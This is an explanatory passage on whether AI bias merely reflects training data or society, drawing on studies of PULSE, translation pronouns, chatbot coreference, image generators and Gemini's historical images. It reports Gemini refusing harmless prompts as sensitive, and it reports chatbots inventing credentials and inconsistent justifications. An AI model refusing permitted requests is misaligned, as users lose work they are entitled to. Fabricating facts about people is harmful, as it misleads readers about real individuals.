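PULSE doesn't quite fit any row of the table because it never calculates how likely a person is to be white, and it stops at a face that matches well enough, which may not be the likeliest one. It also starts from a random point, so two runs can give different faces. The artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces for the Obama picture from the same generator by starting a similar search from different random places. Menon and colleagues saw no effect on the bias when they tried many random starts or changed the region that PULSE searched. They also found that PULSE could match 79 percent of black faces and 83 percent of white ones, a difference too small to explain the results. They concluded that the bias came mainly from the generator, StyleGAN, citing a study in which 72.6 percent of the faces it generated were white. They added that generators of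 this type can leave out rarer kinds of picture, so StyleGAN may itself have exaggerated an imbalance in the Flickr portraits.

Jalal and colleagues used animal pictures to separate the effect of PULSE's search method from the effect of its training data. They trained a newer version of StyleGAN on pictures that were 80 percent dogs and 20 percent cats, then shrank 500 dog pictures and 125 cat pictures to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs and 10 of the dogs into cats, so cats fell from 20 percent of the originals to about 5 percent of the results. When the researchers instead sampled images from the same generator in proportion to their probability, cats made up 18 percent. The training pictures were the same, so the difference came from the search method.

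The experiment also supports part of what LeCun said. When the researchers trained the generator on 80 percent cats instead, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and only one of 500 cats into a dog. The data determined which animal PULSE got wrong more often, much as he had predicted for Senegal, but the size of the gap came from the search. With equal numbers of cats and dogs in training, PULSE made about as many mistakes on each, except when the researchers shrank the pictures to a single pixel.

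A single-pixel picture contains almost no information, so a program that always chose the most likely animal, as in the simplified example, would never produce the rarer one. PULSE fit this description when cats were the majority, producing no dogs, but fit it only roughly when dogs were the majority, since 11 percent of its results were still cats.

Human faces were harder to fix than animals. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, trained PULSE and four other methods twice, once on a set of faces that was more than 80 percent white and once on a set divided about evenly among seven racial categories. They used a classifier to compare the race of each sharpened face with that of the original. Switching to the balanced set reduced the share of test faces for which PULSE got the category wrong only slightly, from 65 percent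 to 59 percent. The same change helped DDRM, a newer method that builds a picture by gradually removing noise, much more, reducing its share from 68 percent to 36 percent.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues also averaged many faces and shrank the result to 4 by 4 pixels, so that it gave no real clue to race. After training on the mostly white set, PULSE produced white faces about 97 percent of the time, by their figures. After training on the balanced set, it produced no white faces, and nearly all its results fell into the categories "Southeast Asian" and "Latino Hispanic". Balancing the data had removed the bias toward white faces, but PULSE still did not reproduce the even mixture. LeCun was right that the training data made the faces in 2020 white, but this did not fully explain why PULSE produced so few others.

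### A measure of amplification

These comparisons all take the group that is more common in the source and subtract its share of the source from its share of the outputs. Zero means the model kept the proportions, and a positive result is amplification. For PULSE with mostly dogs in the training data, the dogs' share rose from 80 percent to about 95, an amplification of about 15 percentage points. Sampling from the same generator amplified the dogs' share by about 2 points. The comparison is fair only if the test cases resemble the training cases or contain no clue to the group, so Jalal and colleagues used four times as many dogs as cats in their test.

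*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of measure three years before the dispute over PULSE. The researchers studied a program that labels the activity in a photograph, such as cooking, and who or what is involved in it. Women were about two-thirds of the cooks in the training photographs, but 84 percent of the cooks in the program's labels for new photographs, an amplification of about 17 percentage points. The gap between women and men grew by about twice as much, from 33 points to 68, because each point that women gained was also a point that men lost.

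The program scored each combination of labels as a whole and gave the photograph the highest-scoring one. That helps when part of a picture is unclear, since a blurry object near a stove may well be a spatula. But by the same reasoning an unclear person near a stove becomes a woman, and always choosing the top score turns a tendency into something closer to a rule. "Tuning" went from 88 percent men in training to 100 percent in the predictions. (Translation programs and image generators have exaggerated stereotypes about occupations in a similar way.)

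Cooking was an unusually bad case. Amplification averaged 5 points across 212 activities, and fewer than half of them showed any. The effect was larger for activities whose training photographs were already lopsided, at about 7 points where one sex made up at least 70 percent. In a second test, on objects that appear in photographs with people, amplification averaged 3.6 points.

Zhao and colleagues then reduced the amplification without changing the training photographs. They had the program label all the test photographs together and lowered the scores of labels that pushed an activity's ratio of men to women more than 5 points away from the training ratio. This cut the average amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and 47.5 percent for objects. Accuracy fell from 24.14 to 24.01 percent for activities and from 45.40 to 45.38 percent for objects, so preserving accuracy was a poor excuse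 for leaving the exaggeration in this program. The corrected program still reproduced the imbalance in its training photographs, and whether it should do so is a separate, normative question.

### Do current models narrow their answers?

The PULSE and cooking-label examples come from older systems. Today's chatbots usually sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely one, which should preserve more variety. But sampling can preserve only the variety left in the model's probabilities, and fine-tuning may already have concentrated those on a few answers.

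*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) argued that current language models repeat themselves and resemble one another. In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of 750 answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. The rest were quite varied and included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Weavers appeared in only 13.6 percent of answers, some of which offered several metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They mainly objected to how the original study judged similarity. Jiang and colleagues had compared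 answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, and by that standard almost any two metaphors about time look alike. Even among pairs of answers that addressed the same question with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent counted as highly similar. Pairs in the original study were highly similar two to three times as often, so the choice of comparison doesn't explain all the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so operators and users can reduce the repetition without retraining the model.

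Whether the river figure shows amplification depends on how many people would also say "river". In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with people, though for other questions. They gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 models with downloadable weights, and compared the models' answers with volunteers' written answers to the same prompts. They scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average score was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for two from different models, and 0.657 for two from different people.

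The second figure is fairer to compare with the human score, since the first compares one model with several people. By the second figure, the models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, all but Basque. The gap between a model's repeated answers and the human ones tended to be larger in languages that the model handled well. Some of the apparent variety in other languages was incoherent text from the smallest models, which could barely handle those languages.

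This is good evidence that these models give a narrower range of answers than people do. It is weaker evidence that they narrow the range found in their training text, because the volunteers did not write that text and nobody compared the answers with it. The models were also smaller and older than the best of late 2026, although the river metaphors suggest that newer models also give certain answers especially often. A narrow range of metaphors does little harm by itself, but a similarly narrow range of political opinions would misrepresent people who hold rarer views.

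### Choices that matter when the data are fixed

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, calls the belief that a model "merely reflects" the bias in its data "surprisingly sticky". She objects that the belief leads developers to put all their effort into fixing the data, which is expensive and often impossible, though she does not deny that data matter. To rebalance a data set, a developer has to know beforehand which characteristics will cause trouble, and needs labels for them and for everything that could stand in for them. The commonly used face data sets had no labels for race, so Laszkiewicz and colleagues had to build their mostly white set from a labeled one.

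Even when the data is fixed, it matters how a program chooses among possible answers. Hooker points to two earlier decisions by developers that also matter: how long to train a model, and whether to use differential privacy, a set of techniques that keep a model from revealing any one person's record. Models generally learn common patterns before rare ones, so a developer who stops training early to save money may lose little accuracy on average but a lot for a small group. Differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any single record and adds random noise. A large group has enough records to make up for this, but a small group may not. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021) adds two more decisions: the model's architecture and its loss function, the formula for the errors that training tries to reduce. Developers can include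 a measure of fairness in that formula, but these measures conflict, so they first have to decide which one to favor.

Some of these decisions have good reasons. A hospital that uses differential privacy, for example, does so to protect its patients. But if the resulting model works poorly for a small group of patients, the hospital cannot blame only its records, because the same records could have produced a model that worked better for that group.

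## Gender and occupation in translations, texts and images

According to the society version of the mirror defense, an output is lopsided because the world is. Gender and occupation are a good test of this because governments publish how many women work in each job. Researchers have compared AI outputs with the training data, with official workforce figures, and with people's beliefs about who does which job, and the three comparisons often give different results. An image generator that shows nine engineers in ten as men may match its training pictures and what most people would guess, yet show a smaller share of women than engineering firms employ. A company that says its model "only reflects society" makes a claim about the workforce, but sometimes the evidence shows only a match with the data or with popular belief.

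### Google Translate's pronouns

The Hungarian pronoun *ő* can mean either "he" or "she", so translating "ő egy mérnök" as "he is an engineer" adds a gender that the original doesn't specify. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) used sentences like this to test which gender Google Translate would assign. They ran 1,019 occupations from American labor statistics through the program in 12 gender-neutral languages.

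Of the English sentences, 58.9 percent had a male pronoun, 11.8 percent a female one and 15.9 percent a neutral one. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest. In the United States, women held 35.9 percent of these jobs on average. Comparing that figure with 11.8 percent is a little unfair to Google, because 11.8 percent is a share of all the sentences, including those with no "he" or "she". Among the sentences that did have one, the female share was 11.8 / (11.8 + 58.9), or about 17 percent, which is still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

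Prates and colleagues assumed that a translation program could be as unequal as society but no more so, and they granted that the case for changing it would be much weaker if its pronouns merely matched the workforce. The pronouns matched the workforce poorly on average and even less well in the details. In healthcare, where women hold at least three-quarters of American jobs, "he" still appeared about twice as often as "she". Translations from Finnish used a female pronoun 34 percent of the time, those from Malay 4 percent and those from Japanese almost never, although the list of jobs was the same. American figures are a rough standard for sentences in Malay, but the Japanese results do not match Japan's workforce either, since it is not almost entirely male.

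In December 2018 Google began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. It explained that the program had learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and had given only one translation per query, so it "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". This is the data version of the defense, but half of the explanation concerns Google's own design choice to show a single translation. A program that shows only the most likely translation exaggerates the pattern in its data rather than replicating it. Google reduced the problem by showing two translations, which did not require the web to change.

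Even a program whose pronouns exactly matched the share of men and women in each occupation would have been a poor translator, because a translation should be faithful to the source sentence. If a Finnish letter describes an engineer named Aino, which is a woman's name, translating the gender-neutral pronoun "hän" as "he" is a mistake even if most engineers are men.

### Language models and popular belief

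For text, the most revealing comparison is with people's beliefs. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four chatbots of that year sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Grammatically, "she" could refer to either. The researchers wrote 15 such sentences, each pairing a job people think of as male with one they think of as female. They made 60 versions by swapping the order of the jobs and switching between "he" and "she", and asked each question three times.

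When the pronoun was "she", the models chose the stereotypically female job 6.8 times as often as the stereotypically male one, and when it was "he", they chose the male job 3.4 times as often as the female one. They pointed out that the pronoun was ambiguous only 5 percent of the time. But when the sentence contradicted the stereotype by naming the doctor Mary and the nurse John, they matched the pronoun to the right name at least 97 percent of the time.

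Kotek and colleagues then ranked the jobs by how often the models chose them for each pronoun, and compared these rankings with official employment figures and with an earlier survey of people's beliefs about how male or female each job was. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For "he", τ was 0.67 with people's beliefs and 0.50 with the employment figures. For "she", the two values were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The models' choices thus matched beliefs somewhat more closely than facts, as one would expect of programs trained on what people write. The models also confined women to stereotypically female jobs more than either the beliefs or the figures would suggest.

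Some guessing is reasonable in a case like this. Suppose that 90 percent of nurses and 40 percent of doctors are women, and that both are equally likely to be late. If the late person is "she", there is about a 69 percent chance (90 out of 130) that it was the nurse. A model that answered in proportion to these odds would say "the doctor" nearly a third of the time, and would give the same answer in all three tries only about 36 percent of the time. The chatbots gave the same answer all three times for 90 percent of the questions. Some of the other pairs, such as carpenters and interior decorators, are more lopsided, and the models may have used other clues as well. But this much consistency suggests that they often gave the likelier answer as if it were certain.

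Kotek and colleagues also ask why it is bad if the models simply reflect society. They answer that past barriers kept women out of certain professions, so even an accurate reflection of today's workforce helps prolong the effects of those barriers. Stereotypes lead adults to discriminate, and children absorb them early and may adjust their interests and career plans to fit. Kotek and colleagues add that leaving the models alone would make sense only if companies intended their products to reflect and amplify biased beliefs, and hardly any would say they do.

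The historical argument shows only that the employment figures have an unjust past, and a statistics office still has to publish them. The argument about purpose is stronger, because the user asked who was late and the correct answer is that the sentence is ambiguous. The models also didn't present their answers as reports about society. One model's explanation was that "he" meant the professor because "professor" was the closest noun. When the same sentence used "she", the model picked the teaching assistant and gave the same reason.

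Developers have since trained models to avoid obvious stereotypes, so researchers have turned to less direct tests. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted a psychology test in which people sort words by pressing keys. People tend to be slower when "women" shares a key with "career" than when it shares one with "family". Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so Lee and Lai measured the length of those steps instead of the time taken. They told a model always to sort men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then gave it a name to sort, such as Steve.

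Across ten such tests, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote on average 53 percent more when the instruction went against the usual association. On the three tests about gender, three other models also wrote more for the pairing that went against the stereotype, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more for the stereotyped one. Refusals, nearly all in the tests about race, differed in the same way. About 85 percent of o3-mini's refusals came when the pairing went against the stereotype, while about 84 percent of Claude's came when the pairing followed it. Lee and Lai attribute Claude's pattern to its safety training. If they are right, a company cannot attribute all of its model's behavior to text from the internet, since another company's model, which presumably learned from much of the same text, did the opposite.

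The test provides less evidence about prejudice. The models also wrote more when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the extra text may only show that an instruction was unusual. Its length may not measure effort either, since Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which removing half of a model's reasoning steps barely lowered its performance.

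Other researchers have tested models' answers for indirect stereotypes. In one test, a model assigns words to one of two names, such as Ben and Julia. If it gives Ben 7 of 8 career words and Julia 6 of 8 family words, its score is 7/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.625, where 0 means no preference and 1 means a complete stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models showed less bias on this test when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning helped less in *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which tested 11 models with questions that hinted at a person's age, gender, caste or other group instead of stating it. When a question did not contain enough information to answer, the models with downloadable weights were more than six times as biased when the group was hinted at as when it was stated. Their developers seem to have trained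 them to be careful about certain words without removing the underlying assumptions.

### Image generators and the workforce

Image generators have to give a person some appearance even when the prompt doesn't describe one. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) used two versions of Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to generate portraits of people in 146 occupations. To avoid judging gender from faces, they first generated pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnic group, such as "Black woman", and sorted those into 24 clusters by appearance. They then counted how many of the occupational portraits fell into clusters associated with the word "woman". For five groups of occupations, the table compares the percentage of portraits in those clusters with the percentage of American workers who are women.

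| Occupations, by women's share | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

The clusters are only a proxy for gender, so small differences mean little. Still, Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes close to women's share of the workforce at both ends of the table and falls well short of it in the middle, where a program that favors the majority can err most. DALL-E 2 shows too few women in every group of occupations, whereas exaggerating stereotypes would produce too few women as engineers and too many as nurses. It defaults to men, much as Google Translate did. Black workers' share of the workforce rises from about 5 percent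 in the lowest fifth of occupations to 22 percent in the highest, yet the share of DALL-E 2's portraits in clusters associated with black people stays between 3 and 6 percent.

Some of these differences come from developers' choices. OpenAI noticed that removing explicit pictures from DALL-E 2's training data had worsened its biases. Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular models that others had made by fine-tuning or adapting Stable Diffusion, and found that the variety of people in the pictures depended on how each model had been changed.

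*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al., 2023) also compared Stable Diffusion's images with American employment figures and found wider gaps than those in the workforce. The paper found that stereotypes could persist even when the user asked for the opposite. The society version of the defense does not excuse that second result, because the user had already ruled out the usual depiction.

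In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, Luu describes an Asian student at MIT who asked the image service Playground AI to turn her picture into a professional LinkedIn photo. It gave her a white face with blue eyes. Online commenters replied that most professional stock photos show white people and that this was "just the average photo". Luu compares the service to a mechanic's booking system that turns a request for winter tires into an oil change because oil changes are more common. Everyone would call that a bug. He allows that such a bug may be hard to fix in an AI model, but that does not mean the model is working correctly. Playground AI's chief executive replied more convincingly that one picture proves little, just as one roll of a die does not show that the die is loaded. Luu then tried the same prompt on his own photo several times. The program usually made him white, and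 when he used a photo with a summer tan, it usually made him look South Asian or African, but never Vietnamese, which he is.

### When the prompt matches the caption

None of these comparisons shows that an image generator exaggerates its training data, and on that question the makers have better evidence on their side. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could check because LAION, the collection that Stable Diffusion learned from, is public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the results with 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job, using a version of the measure of amplification applied earlier to PULSE:

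|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. Engineers were 25 percent women in training and 10 percent in the output, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average for all occupations and prompts was 12.6 points, which looks like strong evidence against the defense.

But captions differ from prompts. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In LAION, captions gave the mechanic's gender for 68 percent of the pictures of female mechanics and 30 percent of the pictures of male ones. Women were 40 percent of the engineers in pictures whose captions gave a gender, 10 percent where the captions did not, and 25 percent overall. A prompt with only the word "engineer" resembles the captions without a gender. Women were also 10 percent of the engineers the model generated, so by that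 comparison it had not amplified the imbalance.

The training captions differed from the prompts in meaning as well as in mentions of gender. Captions containing "president" referred to presidents of companies, a business association and a cricket board, while the model generated images of heads of state for that word. Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the comparison fairer in stages. Leaving out captions that gave a gender reduced the average amplification from 12.6 points to 8.7. Choosing captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 6.8, and doing both reduced it to 4.4. Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced it to 0.7 points, or 2.1 for captions that did not mention gender.

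This is the best evidence for the data version from any study of gender and occupation, but it has gaps. Some amplification remained for two of the four prompts even after both corrections, and the researchers left out occupations where the majority sex differed between the training pictures and the output. The right baseline is also hard to settle. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a later study of Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers, did not estimate one because of the mismatch between captions and prompts, and measured only how the bias changed with the generation settings. Small changes in wording can even reverse the result. Seshadri and colleagues got mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work".

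Their finding does not help the user much, since hardly anyone writes prompts like LAION's captions. Someone who types "engineer" gets a woman in one image out of ten, although one in four of the engineers in the collection was a woman. The model reproduces a habit of caption writers, who leave out what they think readers will assume, and this makes engineering look more male than the training pictures do. Developers could change this by rewriting captions to resemble real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. They also stress that comparing a model's output with its training data is different from comparing it with the real world. A model that matches its training pictures exactly will still misrepresent the workforce if the pictures do.

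### The internet is a poor sample of the workforce

Age is a useful test of whether online data match reality, because a census records it. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models*, examined about 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites. American census data show no systematic difference in age between working men and women. In the online material, women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles, and the gap was widest for jobs with high status and pay. Nine language models trained on internet text made the same association.

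In this case the data version of the defense can be true while the society version is false, because a model that reproduced the internet perfectly would portray working women as younger than they are. When the researchers had ChatGPT write résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, and when it rated résumés, it preferred older men. In an experiment with 459 Americans, people who had searched Google for pictures of occupations had more biased beliefs about age and gender afterward, and more biased hiring preferences. People influenced by such pictures may then produce text and pictures that later models are trained on.

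More representative data would correct an error of this kind, but not an imbalance that exists in the world. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, add that making a model fairer than the world involves guesswork, because nobody has data on a world that doesn't exist yet.

Bridewell and colleagues also answer a more abstract version of the claim that a model only reflects its data. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in 2020 that learning algorithms are only formulas and "can't be racist or sexist", any more than *y* = *ax* + *b* can. Many AI researchers also believe that people are, in effect, algorithms. Bridewell and colleagues point out that the two beliefs together imply that people can't be biased either. Domingos can safely say that a learning algorithm has no social bias before it is trained on any data, but that does not help a company whose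 product is a trained model.

### Accurate generalizations about individuals

Even if a developer corrected the sampling errors and the amplification, so that a model's assumptions about each job matched the workforce exactly, those assumptions might still wrong the people they are applied to. Philosophers disagree about whether accurate generalizations can do this, and several of their examples are about occupations.

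A hypothetical law firm employs 100 women, of whom 80 are assistants and 20 are lawyers, and 100 men, of whom 20 are assistants and 80 are lawyers. A visitor who assumes that every woman is an assistant and every man a lawyer will be right about 80 percent of the people he meets. The people he gets wrong are all female lawyers or male assistants. A female lawyer there will be mistaken for an assistant every time she meets someone who reasons this way.

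Renée Jorgensen Bolinger builds on this unevenness in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020). She separates thinking that something is likely from accepting it, which means relying on it as settled. The visitor may think it 80 percent likely that the woman in front of him is an assistant, but to accept it, he needs enough evidence to justify ignoring the chance that he is wrong. He needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, and the harm here is serious because the same people suffer it repeatedly. This is a form of moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes can affect how much evidence a belief needs to be justified.

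Rima Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), arguing that a belief can itself wrong someone, whether or not anyone acts on it. Philosophers often discuss a case from 1995, when the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington and a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the black people at the club worked there, so the statistics supported her assumption that he did too. Basu holds that people owe each other something in what they believe as well as in what they do, and that the woman had treated Franklin as something to predict from the color of his skin.

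Georgi Gardiner objects in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that morality should not change what counts as good evidence. If it did, two people with the same evidence for the same claim could differ in whether they were justified, just because the claim would hurt somebody in one case. She thinks ordinary standards of evidence can explain much of what goes wrong. The visitor's figures support "she is probably an assistant", but if he drops the "probably", he believes more than they show. The woman at the club overlooked the evidence that the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. When a belief does fit the evidence, Gardiner looks at the wider understanding it belongs to. A person who knows that the firm used to turn women away understands the statistic differently from one who thinks women are suited to assisting.

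Jessie Munton has a related account in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). A statistic can be accurate while the person who uses it is wrong about where it applies. Someone may know the correct share of women among today's engineers but make wrong predictions from it because he assumes it would be the same in another country, in 20 years' time, or if schools taught girls differently. Munton finds this flaw in generalizations about all sorts of things, so her account does not depend on moral encroachment. Her account also suits AI systems well, because developers train a model on data from one time and place and people then use it in others.

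It is debatable whether a language model has beliefs that could wrong anyone in Basu's sense. Bolinger's argument applies more easily to language models, because a program and the people who use its output can both rely on a generalization as settled, whether or not the program believes anything.

Luu asked ChatGPT for short biographies of people who work in technology. It tended to say that the women had done diversity work, even when there was no public record of any, and to give the men degrees from famous engineering schools they had not attended. The problem is clearest in a letter of reference. Even if women in technology do more diversity work than men, a letter that credits a particular woman with work she has not done is false, and its readers will take it as fact. Bolinger would say that a mistake would do too much harm to risk on this evidence, and Gardiner that the evidence never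 supported an unqualified claim. Either way, a reference should contain what the writer knows about the candidate, not what the writer infers about her from workforce statistics.

A stock image of an engineer is different because it shows nobody in particular. If the engineer is a man, no woman has been mistaken for anything, and moral encroachment gives little reason to object to the picture. The harm comes from thousands of such pictures, which can teach viewers that a pattern is fixed, the error that Munton describes. That is a reason for the maker of an image generator to care about the whole range of its output, and perhaps to show more women than the workforce contains. (Google's attempt to diversify Gemini's pictures shows that this can also go wrong.)

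A user who asks what share of American nurses are women needs the actual figure, and a model that softened it to avoid a stereotype would be misleading. Munton's account suggests that a good answer would also give the year and the country, and the reasons for the imbalance if the user wants to predict anything from it. The question about the doctor and the nurse falls between the letter and the statistic. The answer "Probably the nurse, but the sentence doesn't say" uses the same workforce figures as "the nurse", but leaves open that the doctor could be a woman.

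## Gemini's inaccurate historical images

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to Gemini, its chatbot. Within three weeks it had produced black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings, and had apparently refused to show white people (Gizmodo, 2024). On February 22 Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and that this was "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

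No version of the mirror defense fits Gemini's pictures of black German soldiers from the 1940s. Hardly any German soldiers were black at the time, the Nazi regime persecuted black people, and users who requested a German soldier had not asked for a black one. Google introduced the racial variety, and pictures closer to the historical record would have served users better.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, publicly explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and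 refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He agreed that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

Raghavan is fairly candid here, since he blames Google's own choices. He is less convincing when he then mentions hallucinations, the false statements that all language models sometimes produce. By his own account, Gemini's images of soldiers resulted from a policy that Google had chosen and had not limited to the right cases.

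### Adding variety to a prompt

Raghavan did not explain what "tuned" meant. Google may have trained the model further, or its software may have added words to users' prompts before passing them to Imagen 2, the model that generated the pictures. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of added words on two other generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. The paper could not test Gemini because Google had turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

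The researchers asked for pictures of people who took part in historical events, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". They used software to sort the faces into seven racial categories, then compared the result with what Wikipedia indicated about the real participants. For example, if everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, black and East Asian faces, the picture is right about five of the seven categories. It correctly includes white people and leaves out four other groups, but it wrongly includes black and East Asian people.

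DALL-E 3 got 64.9 percent of the categories right without the added phrase and 56.6 percent with it. The average number of surplus groups in a picture rose from about 1.3 to 2.0. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7 to 58.6 percent. The pictures were quite inaccurate even without the request for diversity, though some of the measured error may come from the face-classification software, since each face it misclassifies can add a group that isn't there.

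Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up the participants on Wikipedia and add the facts to the prompt, while keeping the request for diversity. DALL-E 3's accuracy rose to 68.6 percent, higher than with the plain prompt. The test somewhat favors this method because the researchers also took the correct answers from Wikipedia. Still, the result suggests that Gemini could have shown a diverse range of people in generic images, such as those of dog walkers, without producing inaccurate historical ones, such as those of black Vikings.

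Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, trace the Gemini images to developers' wider habit of treating any distinction between groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that a fair model would treat all groups alike. A developer could get very high scores on such tests without finding out that its model depicted black men in Nazi uniforms.

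Wang and colleagues propose an alternative with eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half of the questions require a model to distinguish between groups, such as by identifying which religious group could more reasonably seek asylum from persecution in a given country. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on this half, while random guessing scores one-third. In the other half, the model should treat the groups the same, so it cannot do well overall by drawing distinctions everywhere. They also found that some existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing real differences.

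### What the user wants to know

Wang and colleagues distinguish between descriptive questions, normative questions, and questions that could be read either way. Requests for pictures can be divided similarly.

Someone who types "a 1943 German soldier" wants to know what such a soldier looked like. The prompt gives a date and an army, so the user will probably take the face as historical information, just like the helmet. The German army did recruit a few thousand Indian prisoners of war, and a picture of one of them would be accurate if the user had asked about those recruits. But it would mislead as an unexplained answer to the general prompt, because people expect a typical example. The image doesn't have to match history if the user asks for something like the cast of a musical about the Founding Fathers.

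The prompt "a doctor" gives no place or date. The user may need a picture for a clinic's leaflet or a children's book and is not asking what share of doctors are women. The generator has to choose a sex, an age and a skin color that the prompt doesn't specify.

"Doctors in Japan in 1950" settles some of these details. Nearly all the doctors should be Japanese, although Japan was still under Allied occupation and American army doctors worked there too. Most should be men, but Japanese women had been practicing medicine for decades, so one woman in a group of six is plausible, while three would suggest an equality that did not exist. The user's purpose matters more here than with the soldier, because a textbook needs a typical hospital, while a novelist may be writing about a hospital's only female doctor.

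An image generator should therefore identify which details the prompt determines, keep those fixed, and vary only the rest. Gemini seems to have varied people's appearance without first checking whether the prompt determined it.

### Are current proportions neutral?

For the open prompt, one apparently neutral policy is to match the workforce. If 40 percent of doctors are women, 40 percent of the pictures would show women. Anyone can check the pictures against official figures, the developer doesn't have to decide what doctors ought to look like, and people who see many such pictures will not get a false idea of the profession. The policy would also have corrected the image generators that showed far fewer women than the workforce has.

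But the developer still has to decide which workforce to match. Women's share of doctors varies widely between countries, and within a country it differs between surgeons and pediatricians and between recent graduates and doctors near retirement. A world average would include many more Chinese and Indian doctors than a user in Ohio probably expects. Matching the user's country seems more natural, but that is also a choice about whom the picture is for.

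The policy also works less well for single requests than for large numbers of them. If each picture has a 40 percent chance of showing a woman, a set of four will show only men about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). If an ethnic group makes up 5 percent of doctors, about 81 percent of sets of four will include nobody from that group (0.95⁴). A user from the group who wants a picture for a leaflet might reasonably prefer Google's aim of showing a range of people.

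Matching current proportions is therefore no more neutral than other policies, because it depends on the premise that pictures of imaginary people should follow employment statistics. That premise is good when viewers will treat the pictures as information about the profession, but weak when they only need an illustration. Whatever the developer chooses, it can tell users what the default is and let them change it.

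### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its first example is an unnamed "major AI model", recognizable as Gemini, that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributes the changes to training that put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan had described an oversight.

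The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's best-known example is a set of pictures, but the order does not directly cover image generators because it defines a language model as one that produces text.

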